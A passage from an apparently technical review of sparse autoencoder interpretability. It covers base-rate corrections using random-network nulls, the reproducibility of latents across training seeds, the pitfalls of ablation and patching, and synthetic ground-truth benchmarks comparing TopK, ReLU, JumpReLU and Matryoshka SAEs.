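Their experiments with tighter limits are better evidence. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, the highest similarity a latent could reach with a perpendicular feature fell from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial alignment of the decoder therefore explains little of the probing result, though it may explain some of the editing result. The encoder was unrestricted throughout, so the SAE could still have learned something.

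Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that SAEs may represent features with groups of latents instead of single ones. They repeated the probing test with the best five latents for each concept, and fully trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3% to 8%. They reply that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so evidence for groups would not justify those uses. This seems right for claims about a named latent, but an SAE could still be useful for other purposes.

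Like Heap and colleagues, they describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They also report that three of four SAE designs missed most of the known features in artificial data, despite reconstructing the data well. They recommend training the baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing them on each measure separately, instead of looking for one overall pass or fail.

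### Why equal averages can hide real latents

Suppose a trained network has 600 latents that fire on single words, with an average score of 0.90, and 400 that respond to broader subjects, with an average of 0.75. The overall average is 0.84. A random network whose 1,000 latents all fire on single words could have the same average. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that all the trained network's latents were equally suspect, even though the random network has no counterpart to the 400 broader ones.

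The results from the largest Pythia model are a mild example of this. A high-scoring latent that fires on one word looks much like a latent from a random network, so its score is almost no evidence of learning. The same score is much better evidence for a latent with high entropy, because high-scoring latents of that kind had no close equivalent in the random versions. Researchers should therefore compare a latent with similar null latents, such as those with similar entropy and firing frequency, rather than with the average of the whole null.

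### From a null to a base rate

The share of candidates that pass in the trained network, *p*, equals πs + (1 − π)a. A null supplies the missing *a*, so anyone who also knows *s* can solve for the base rate:

π = (p − a) / (s − a)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of the latents in a trained network pass a test, 45% pass in a suitable null, and the test is known to catch 90% of real features. The base rate of real features is then (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45), or one third. Of 900 latents, 300 are real, and 270 of those pass. The 600 spurious latents produce another 270 passes, so the positive predictive value is one half.

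The sensitivity *s* is usually hard to measure, because measuring it requires features known to be real. But *s* cannot be more than 1, which sets a minimum on the share of latents that are real. With *p* = 0.60 and *a* = 0.45, at least 27% of all latents are real, and at least 45% of those that pass are real. If *s* were 0.7, these figures would be 60% and 70%.

Errors in *a* are more serious. If spurious latents in the trained network actually pass 55% of the time, the base rate in the original example falls from 33% to 14%, and the positive predictive value from 50% to 21%. This could happen if training creates kinds of artefact that a random network lacks. The estimate of *a* could also be too high, because a random network may contain more single-word latents than a trained one, and these pass easily. If *a* exceeds *p*, the formula gives a negative base rate, which means the null does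 not represent the spurious latents in the trained network or the samples are too small.

Small samples also make the base rate estimate imprecise. With 100 latents from each network, as in Heap and colleagues' samples, its 95% interval would be roughly 8% to 59%, even if *s* were known exactly. With 2,500 from each, the interval would extend about five percentage points either side of the estimate.

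Separate calculations for different kinds of latent can be more useful than one overall rate. Suppose that 50% of high-entropy latents pass in the trained network and only 5% pass in the null, with *s* still at 0.9. The base rate for this group is then 53%, and 95% of the latents that pass are real. A reader who applied the overall figure of 50% to a passing latent from this group would be much too sceptical.

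The formula requires pass rates, so it doesn't work with the average scores that papers usually publish. Putting Korznikov and colleagues' averages of 0.90 and 0.87 into it, with *s* = 1, would give a base rate of 23%, but that number would be meaningless because the same average can come from very different pass rates. If every latent scored 0.87, none would pass a threshold of 0.9. If most were nearly perfect and a few were useless, the average could still be 0.87, but most would pass.

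The 30% figure for the frozen encoder is a pass rate, so we can use it to estimate the base rate roughly. The fully trained SAE had an average interpretability score of 0.90 out of 1. At most a third of its latents can therefore have scored 0.7 or lower, so at least two-thirds scored above 0.7. With *p* = 0.67, *a* = 0.30 and *s* = 1, the base rate is at least 52%. "Real" here means only that SAE training produced a more describable pattern than a random encoder would have, and the calculation assumes that spurious latents in the trained SAE pass as often as latents with random encoders. With Heap and colleagues' random networks as the null, *a* could be much higher and the base rate much lower.

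Researchers also need to measure *p* and *a* with the same pipeline. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that choices about how to produce and score labels account for most of the variation in auto-interpretability scores. Researchers therefore can't combine a false-positive rate from one paper with a pass rate from another. Even within one pipeline, a small gap between *p* and *a* may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that benchmark scores for a fixed SAE vary when only the random seed changes.

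## Checking a candidate by retraining and by intervention

Researchers can use randomized copies of a network to estimate how often a test passes artefacts. To learn more about a particular latent, they can retrain the SAE and see whether the latent reappears, or alter the latent's activation and see whether the network's output changes.

### Matching latents between two runs

The latents in an SAE have no natural order. If someone shuffles the encoder and decoder weights in the same way, the SAE computes the same reconstruction, but latent 500 may now be latent 9,000. To tell whether a latent has reappeared after retraining, researchers therefore have to look for its counterpart in the other dictionary.

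Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other so as to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Pairing A1 with B1 first, as the most similar pair, would leave A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825.

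They matched the encoder and decoder weights separately, then applied the earlier definition of a shared latent, with its threshold of 0.7. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead of using the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same proportion of shared latents.

Even a similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, almost never occurs by chance, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. When a latent reappears, something the two runs share must have produced it. That could be a feature of the network, but it could also be the text or the training method.

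### How much the dictionaries overlap

The 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B came from SAEs with 131,000 latents. The overlap was 42% for SAEs with 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M. It fell when they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training.

These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest latents for each token. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between runs on GPT-2, but those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

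Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a close match for each latent. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is higher than the 42% for Pythia partly because they compared only decoder directions, but the model and layer also differed. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

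The following table shows their results for several types of SAE on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.86 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |
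| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain about the same variance, but the ReLU latents are more stable. Their stability therefore isn't due only to ReLU SAEs reconstructing the activations less accurately at a similar number of active latents.

In the main TopK setting, the share of latents that almost never reappeared fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% and was still there after 10 billion tokens.

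*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It used the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma-2-2B, the overlap for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%.

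These runs may have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if each run had started from different random weights. If the runs did share their starting weights, independent runs would probably overlap less.

SAEs trained on only 25 to 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and even those trained on 5 million did about as well on sparse probing. A good score on these measures therefore does little to show that another run would produce the same latents.

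### Latents that rarely reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappears in at least 95%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents but only 11% of those for stable latents, and the descriptions of stable latents mentioned phrases more often. Using only the description, GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable.

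Unstable latents also had less effect on the network's predictions. The researchers removed groups of latents from the reconstruction and put the result back into the network. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity, but removing the stable ones still harmed predictions more.

Unstable latents may not be just noise, because their directions were concentrated in a part of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, rather than scattered at random. The same part accounted for most of their directions in other runs. The SAEs seemed to represent the same region using different sets of directions. Similarly, two people can describe every position on a map with no axes in common, if one uses north and east and the other uses north-east and south-east.

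To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the known features poorly, although the region they covered was more consistent than chance.

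The experiment shows that real structure can produce unstable latents, but some of those in GPT-2 may have other causes. An unstable latent is weak evidence for a claim about one direction, though it may still belong to a region that the network uses.

### What the overlap says about the base rate

Suppose a share π of the latents in a dictionary are real. When researchers retrain the SAE, real latents reappear at a rate *r* and spurious ones at a rate *c*. The overlap between the two runs is then

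m = πr + (1 − π)c

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (m − c) / (r − c)

The formula has the same form as the correction for false positives in the last section, with reappearance as the test. For the overlap of 30% in Llama, the base rate depends heavily on *r* and *c*:

| Rate for real latents (*r*) | π if c = 0 | π if c = 0.1 | π if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
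| 0.4 | 75% | 67% | 50% |

If spurious latents never reappear, an overlap of 30% means that 30% of the latents are real if real ones always reappear, and 50% if real ones reappear only 60% of the time. The overlap therefore doesn't imply that 70% of the latents are spurious. It implies that at least 30% are real, provided that spurious latents never reappear. If spurious latents could reappear as often as 30% of the time, the overlap sets no minimum.

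The same quantities give the probability that a single latent is real. With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, the base rate is 40%, and 80% of the latents that reappear are real. Of the latents that don't reappear, 23% are also real, so one failed retraining is not enough to dismiss a latent.

Comparing more runs can identify real latents that a single comparison misses. Paulo and Belrose found that 58% of latents were unique to one SAE when they compared two SAEs on Pythia-160M, but only about 35% were when they compared nine. If spurious latents never reappear in another run, using nine SAEs instead of two raises the minimum share of real latents from 42% to about 65%.

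But a small *c* matters more when a spurious latent has several chances to reappear. If it has a 5% chance of reappearing in each run, independently, it has a 34% chance of reappearing in at least one of eight runs. Researchers can reduce this problem by requiring a latent to reappear in most runs, but they will miss more of the real features that only some runs find.

A single value of *r* is also a simplification. If every real latent had a 60% chance of reappearing, most would reappear in roughly 60% of the 95 comparison runs in GPT-2, but few latents were in that middle range. An average of 0.6 could instead mean that some real latents almost always reappear and others almost never do. Researchers would then keep missing the same real latents however many times they retrained.

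### Why artefacts reappear and real features do not

Retrained SAEs share the same network, text and training method, so an artefact of any of these can appear every time. In an extreme case, two principal component analyses of the same activations will find the same components, provided no two components explain equal amounts of variance, but few researchers would conclude that every component is a feature. High overlap can simply mean that the training problem has one clear solution, so the greater stability of ReLU SAEs does not prove that more of their latents are real.

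Some evidence suggests that *c* is low for one kind of artefact. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although detection scores could still be high. Retraining can therefore expose artefacts that pass an auto-interpretability test. But a trained network may contain artefacts that a random one does not, and those could be more stable.

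For example, an SAE may learn a cue that usually accompanies a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses a simplified model to argue that sparsity pressure can favour this. Reasoning takes many forms, so it needs many dimensions to describe, while its usual cues may need only a few. An SAE can therefore reduce its activity by representing the cues instead. The same pressure would apply in every training run, so each run could learn a latent for the cue, and a researcher might label it "reasoning" each time.

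Real features can also be missing from many or all of the runs. Three SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. A real latent would reappear about 8% of the time if each run found a different random 8% of the features, but it would always reappear if every run found the same 8%. The recovery rate alone therefore doesn't determine *r*, but it shows that a feature's absence from a second dictionary is weak evidence that the feature is spurious.

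### Whether matching latents have the same effect

Two latents can have similar directions but fire on different inputs, in which case removing them would affect the network differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its match from another run, and compared the changes in the network's output. If δ is the change from the original latent and δ′ is the change from its match, then the error is

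ε = ‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

with both terms summed over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. For example, a match that changed the output in the same way but only half as much would just pass.

In layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed the test, compared with 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. Some pairs with similar directions still failed, including 208 of the 512 pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2 whose encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7. A rule that Li fitted beforehand on a separate setting predicted most outcomes well but required a decoder similarity of 0.96.

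As controls, Li matched latents with SAEs whose decoder directions were random, and also swapped the matches among trained latents. Almost none of these control pairs passed, so luck does not explain why the other pairs did. But a cue that every SAE learns would also have a similar effect in each run, so passing the test doesn't show that a latent's label is correct.

### Why activations do not determine an intervention's effect

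Researchers often choose latents to steer or ablate because their activations correlate with a behaviour. Guo and colleagues showed that such a correlation generally doesn't determine what the intervention will do. In their simplest example, a network's activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, but raising that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Another network, whose output depends only on the first coordinate, would produce identical data, but raising that coordinate by 1 would raise its output by 1.

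Their general argument works in the same way. Let F(*x*) be the output for an activation *x*, and let ζ be any direction along which none of the recorded activations differ. If *x*₁ is one of those activations, the function

F(*x*) + ζ · (*x* − *x*₁)

gives the same outputs as F on all the recorded activations. But if an intervention moves the activation by Δ, the two functions predict effects that differ by ζ · Δ, which could be any size and have either sign. Data from ordinary prompts cannot rule out either function unless the intervention stays within the directions along which those prompts vary.

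In Guo and colleagues' experiments, most of the typical steering edit fell outside those directions. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 in each group, and 11 points can vary in at most 10 dimensions. Larger groups would cover more directions, so the small groups partly explain this result, but the limitation is still serious for researchers who select latents from a few dozen contrasting prompts.

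A language model's weights are available, so researchers can measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient ∇F, and the predicted effect of a small edit is

Δ · ∇F(*x*)

Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe on four model-SAE pairs, covering GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B. The probe related the model's confidence in the right answer to the activation along the latent's direction at the last token. They then ablated latents one at a time and checked whether each prediction was right about confidence rising or falling.

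Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe was right in 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of the reason is that a prediction of zero counts as a miss. The probe reads only the last token, so if a latent fires only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts that ablation will change nothing. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted little or no change for about a third of the ablations where the gradient predicted a larger one. Guessing on all the others would have made it right about a third of the time overall. It scored only 17% to 22% on these models, probably because it also predicted zero for other ablations with tiny effects, or because it was wrong more often than right when it did predict a change.

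A probe can be systematically wrong about the sign of a latent's effect. Suppose a latent reduces the model's confidence and fires most strongly when confidence is already high. Its activation would correlate with high confidence, so a probe would predict that removing the latent lowers confidence, but removing it would raise confidence further.

Guo and colleagues chose an example from the larger Gemma model after seeing the overall results. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the latent that ranked first in their statistical search had almost no effect when they ablated it. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Both latents had passed the search, but their ranks did not indicate the size or direction of their effects.

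The gradient predicts effects reliably only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered individual latents at five times their highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. At such strengths, researchers have to run the intervention to know what it will do.

### A small test of 22 matched latents

A latent can match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. In a July 2026 forum post, *I Ran a Causal Test on Sparse Autoencoders*, mohamed_bal (2026) reported that 17 of 22 matched latents never fired when the feature they supposedly represented was present. The post's title describes this as 77% of "recovered" features being causally inert. The experiment was small, used an artificial network and had not been peer reviewed.

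A longer preprint, Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, explains the method. The network encoded 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the most similar decoder direction. He then presented each feature alone 500 times. If the matching latent never fired, ablating it could have no effect.

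The figure of 17 out of 22 came from a deliberately poor SAE and counts the nearest match for every feature, however distant. Bal usually counted a feature as recovered only if its similarity was at least 0.90. In this configuration, only about 11% of the features, or two or three of the 22, reached that threshold. Only one of the 17 inert latents is known to have reached it, with a similarity of 0.92. The title's claim about "recovered" features therefore greatly overstates the result.

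When Bal retrained the same configuration with tighter control over the computation, 18 of the 22 features met the standard, and three of their latents were inert. In a better SAE, all 22 features met it, and two of their latents were inert. He also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, using a weaker standard of 0.5. Seven concepts met it, and one of their latents was inert. With only seven cases, the true share of inert latents could be from below 1% to 58%.

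The similarity was above 0.999 in both of the better SAE's failures. The network had placed pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one latent for each line. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so it fired for one feature and never for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so it matched the latent to both features. Checking the sign would have caught this error without any intervention.

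The same two pairs also caused inert matches in the poor SAE. A researcher using this matching method would have seen the false matches reappear after retraining and might have become more confident in them.

Steering gave the opposite result from ablation. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which it can never take on its own, the output for the missing feature rose strongly. So a direction can control a feature that the latent never detects. Monitoring a feature requires evidence that the latent fires when the feature is present, and successful steering does not provide it.

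### How interventions can mislead

Ablation can miss a latent that the network uses. In an earlier example, two nodes carried the same information, so removing either one changed nothing. Ablation can also trigger compensation elsewhere in the network. Suppose a latent adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and a later component adds 2 whenever the score is low. Removing the latent lowers the score by only 1. Holding the later component at its original value during the ablation would reveal the full effect of 3.

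Suppose half of the candidates are real, meaning the network uses them, and an ablation test passes 60% of the real candidates and 5% of the others. A candidate that passes then has a 92% chance of being real, while one that fails still has a 30% chance. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a candidate than passing is for it.

Interventions can also create an effect that does not occur when the network runs normally. In patching, a common method, researchers replace part of an activation with its value from a different input. Patching a single direction can change the output as expected even if the network does not normally use that direction, because the direction may combine two parts that the network never uses together. Researchers call this a subspace patching illusion.

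As an example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 for every review. Neither coordinate carries information about sentiment to the output. Now consider the direction halfway between them:

d = (1, 1) / √2

A negative review has the activation (−1, 0), and a positive one has (1, 0). Their readings along *d* are −0.71 and 0.71, so *d* separates the two perfectly. Patching the positive reading into the negative review adds 1.41 × *d*, which is (1, 1), and gives

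(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which changes the output by activating a part of the network that the network does not use to process reviews. The direction therefore appears, misleadingly, both to represent sentiment and to control the output.

Ablation would not expose the illusion, because removing the component along *d* from the negative review's activation leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which also changes the output. Researchers can detect the illusion by patching the two coordinates separately. Patching the first gives (1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as the original activation. Patching the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both reviews.

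In a real network, researchers don't know in advance which two parts of a direction to separate. They can split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't, then patch only the first part. If the effect disappears, the original result was probably an illusion. The split is easiest to find when the next step is a single matrix multiplication, because researchers can calculate which directions the matrix maps to zero.

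The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction by maximizing the effect of patching it, since the search can select any direction that changes the output. Directions from an SAE should be less vulnerable at first, because the SAE is trained to reconstruct ordinary activations, and including a coordinate that never varies doesn't improve the reconstruction. But choosing the strongest of thousands of latents by their steering effects brings back some of the risk. To check for this, researchers can compare the effect of steering with how much the activation along that direction varies on ordinary text.

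## Benchmarks in which the true features are known

Retraining and intervention give only indirect evidence about which latents are real. Researchers can get direct evidence by generating activations from ground-truth features they have chosen, training an SAE on those activations, and comparing every latent with the chosen features. In these tests, a latent counts as real if it matches a ground-truth feature.

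### Building activations from known features

Researchers choose *n* directions in a space of *D* dimensions, usually at random, one for each feature, and give each feature a firing rate and a typical strength. To generate one activation, they randomly draw which features are active and how strong each one is, then add up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The superposition hypothesis is therefore true of this data by construction. The SAE is given only these sums, and must recover the directions from millions of them.

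Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each feature fired independently, which is unrealistic because concepts in text tend to occur together.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and more structured dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, just as a text that mentions a golden retriever also mentions a dog. Children of the same parent never fire together. Weak random correlations also link the features.

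### Matching latents to features

The simplest way to score an SAE is to find the latent closest to each true feature and count the feature as recovered if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold matters because a latent can be a mixture of features. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it would count as recovering both at a threshold of 0.7 but neither at 0.8.

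Average similarities are harder to interpret, because the best of many matches is fairly good even by chance. Two random directions in 100 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. The best match among *n* random directions is much closer, at roughly

√(2 ln *n* / *D*) = √(2 × 8.07 / 100) ≈ 0.40

for 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. This approximation is slightly high, and an exact formula given by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso yields about 0.36. In their own dataset, the corresponding figure is only 0.15. An average best similarity of 0.36 would therefore mean that an SAE had learned nothing in the first setting, but it would be well above chance in the second.

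A common alternative is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The Hungarian algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, and the MCC is the average similarity of the pairs, usually cosine similarity despite the name. If there are fewer latents than features, some features remain unpaired and do not affect the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ignore the sign of the similarity, so a latent pointing exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match. Bal's inert latents, described earlier, show why this can mislead.

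One-to-one pairing hides duplicates, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report uniqueness. They match each latent to its closest feature, then divide the number of distinct features matched by the number of latents. If four latents are closest to features A, A, B and C, the uniqueness is three quarters.

All of these measures concern directions. To check whether a latent fires at the right times, researchers treat it as a detector for its matched feature. Suppose a latent fires on 100 samples, 80 of which contain the feature, and the feature occurs in 160 samples altogether. The latent's precision is 80/100 = 0.8, and its recall is 80/160 = 0.5. The F1 score combines the two:

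F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.62

### Recovered features and real latents

Precision and recall can also describe a whole dictionary. Precision is then the fraction of latents that closely match a true feature, and recall is the fraction of true features matched by at least one latent. Suppose there are 1,000 true features and an SAE has 400 latents. 300 of the latents closely match a true feature, but some match the same one, so together they cover only 200 features. Precision is 300/400, or 75%, and recall is 200/1,000, or 20%.

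Only the 75% is a base rate, because it is the share of candidates that are real. Someone who read that the SAE "recovers 20% of the true features" might wrongly conclude that 80% of its latents were spurious. The 20% is recall, which matters more to someone who wants to know whether the SAE would have found a particular feature, such as one for deception.

Published scores often do not make this distinction clear, but it depends on what the researchers averaged over.

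| Score | Averaged over | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true features with a close match | True features | Recall |
| Share of latents with a close match | Latents | Precision, or the base rate |
| MCC with fewer latents than features | Latents | Precision |
| MCC with more latents than features | True features | Recall |
| F1 in SynthSAEBench | Latents | Precision |

A complete list of features also lets researchers measure the errors of another test. They know which latents are real and which are spurious, so they can count how many of each pass the test, which gives *s* and *a* directly. Chanin similarly uses SynthSAEBench to check whether other SAE scores track true quality.

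### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE on their artificial data: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of its latents and then with larger and larger groups, which encourages it to put general concepts in the first group. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active at once, and both numbers matched the data. Researchers would not know either number for a language model.

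In the simpler version of the test, every feature fired in 0.625% of samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8.

The TopK result also determines the base rate. Recovering about 3,197 features requires nearly all of the 3,200 latents, so nearly all of them must be real. The activations therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the other three failures came from the SAEs or their training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit of 20 latents per sample allows fewer alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies the same limit only on average across a batch.

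In the more realistic version, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

An SAE can have high explained variance despite such low recall because a small share of the features accounts for most firings. An SAE that recovered only the most frequent 8% of these features would cover about 55% of all firings, and one that recovered the most frequent 43% would cover about 99%. Low recall is therefore less serious for someone interpreting typical activations than for someone looking for a rare feature.

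These results do not determine the base rate for the other three SAEs. If 8% of the features each had one matching latent, 8% of the latents would be real. If each of those features had three near-identical latents, 24% of the latents would be real.

The test is also harder than it looks, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions interfere substantially with one another. Projecting an activation onto a feature's direction gives about 1 if the feature is active and about 0 if it is not, plus noise from the other features with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. A threshold of 1 would catch about 10 of the 20 active features, along with roughly 50 of the 3,180 inactive ones. For SynthSAEBench, the same calculation gives noise of about 0.2 relative to the signal, so almost no inactive feature would pass.

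### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on their 16,384 features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They tested five types of SAE, with five training runs at each sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with an average F1 of about 0.88 at the best setting.

This average implies a fairly high base rate. F1 cannot exceed 1, so for the average to reach 0.88, at least 76% of the latents must score above 0.5 and at least 40% above 0.8. But even if every latent matched a different true feature, the SAE would recover only 25% of the features, because it has only 4,096 latents.

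For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain almost all the information needed to detect those features. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on the true labels and chose each probe's threshold to maximize F1. They counted an SAE latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero, so some of the gap could come from poorly placed thresholds for the latents.

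Allowing more latents to be active raised their recall as detectors but lowered their precision. No sparsity level brought their F1 close to that of the probes.

Matching Pursuit SAEs give the clearest warning against judging an SAE by variance explained alone. They pick the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on the remainder. These SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1 scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, while its MCC and F1 fell. It apparently used chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without learning the features.

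A wider dictionary can do much better on the same data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an MCC of 0.90 with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, and an average F1 of 0.95 for the rarest quarter of the features. SAEs therefore do not always miss rare features. However, the rarest features in SynthSAEBench have a base firing rate of 1 in 2,000, and about half of the features in the long-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues are rarer than that.

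### Why wrong latents can reconstruct better than true ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, explain why training can favour mixtures of features. They built five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time, and made the first tend to fire with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five perfectly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include part of the first.

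This mixing lowers the reconstruction error because a latent for one feature can also supply part of another feature that is probably present. When the researchers made the first feature negatively correlated with the others, the latents included a negative amount of it instead. They suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a small, meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

A larger test had 50 features, with about 11 active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions, limited it to five active latents, and measured a squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained under the same limit had an error of 2.73, although its latents were mixtures of features. Someone choosing between them by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one. When the researchers allowed too many active latents instead, many latents remained correct.

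A dictionary with too few latents creates a similar incentive. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares such a dictionary to a language with so few words that "sidewalktree" would be worth having as a word.

An SAE can also find the right directions and still give the wrong activations. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE and prove that, for certain arrangements of features, using the true directions minimizes its reconstruction error. Suppose three features are 120 degrees apart in a plane and are active at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Reading along each direction subtracts half of the other two strengths:

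0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3

0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0

0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3, which ReLU changes to 0

All three latents match the true directions perfectly, but only one fires, at less than half the correct strength. The MCC would be 1 even though two active features went undetected. Cui and colleagues show that this problem disappears when features are so sparse that usually at most one is active.

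*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more encouraging result. It proves that adjusting each latent's offset during training, so that the latent fires at a suitable rate, recovers all the features if the data follow the paper's statistical model. The two results are compatible because their methods and assumptions about the data differ. Together they show that recovery depends on how sparse and separable the features are, which is not known for a language model.

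### Why the rankings of Matryoshka SAEs differ

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka SAEs to be the best at learning true features, while Korznikov and colleagues found them among the worst. The results differ partly because the data differ. A Matryoshka SAE's first group of latents has to reconstruct the whole activation alone, which should help when some features are more general than others, as in SynthSAEBench's feature hierarchies. When every feature is independent and equally frequent, no small group of features can reconstruct the activation well, so training pushes the first latents to become mixtures of features.

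But Korznikov and colleagues also trained their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka still came last. The following table shows the average similarity between true features and their closest latents.

| SAE type | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

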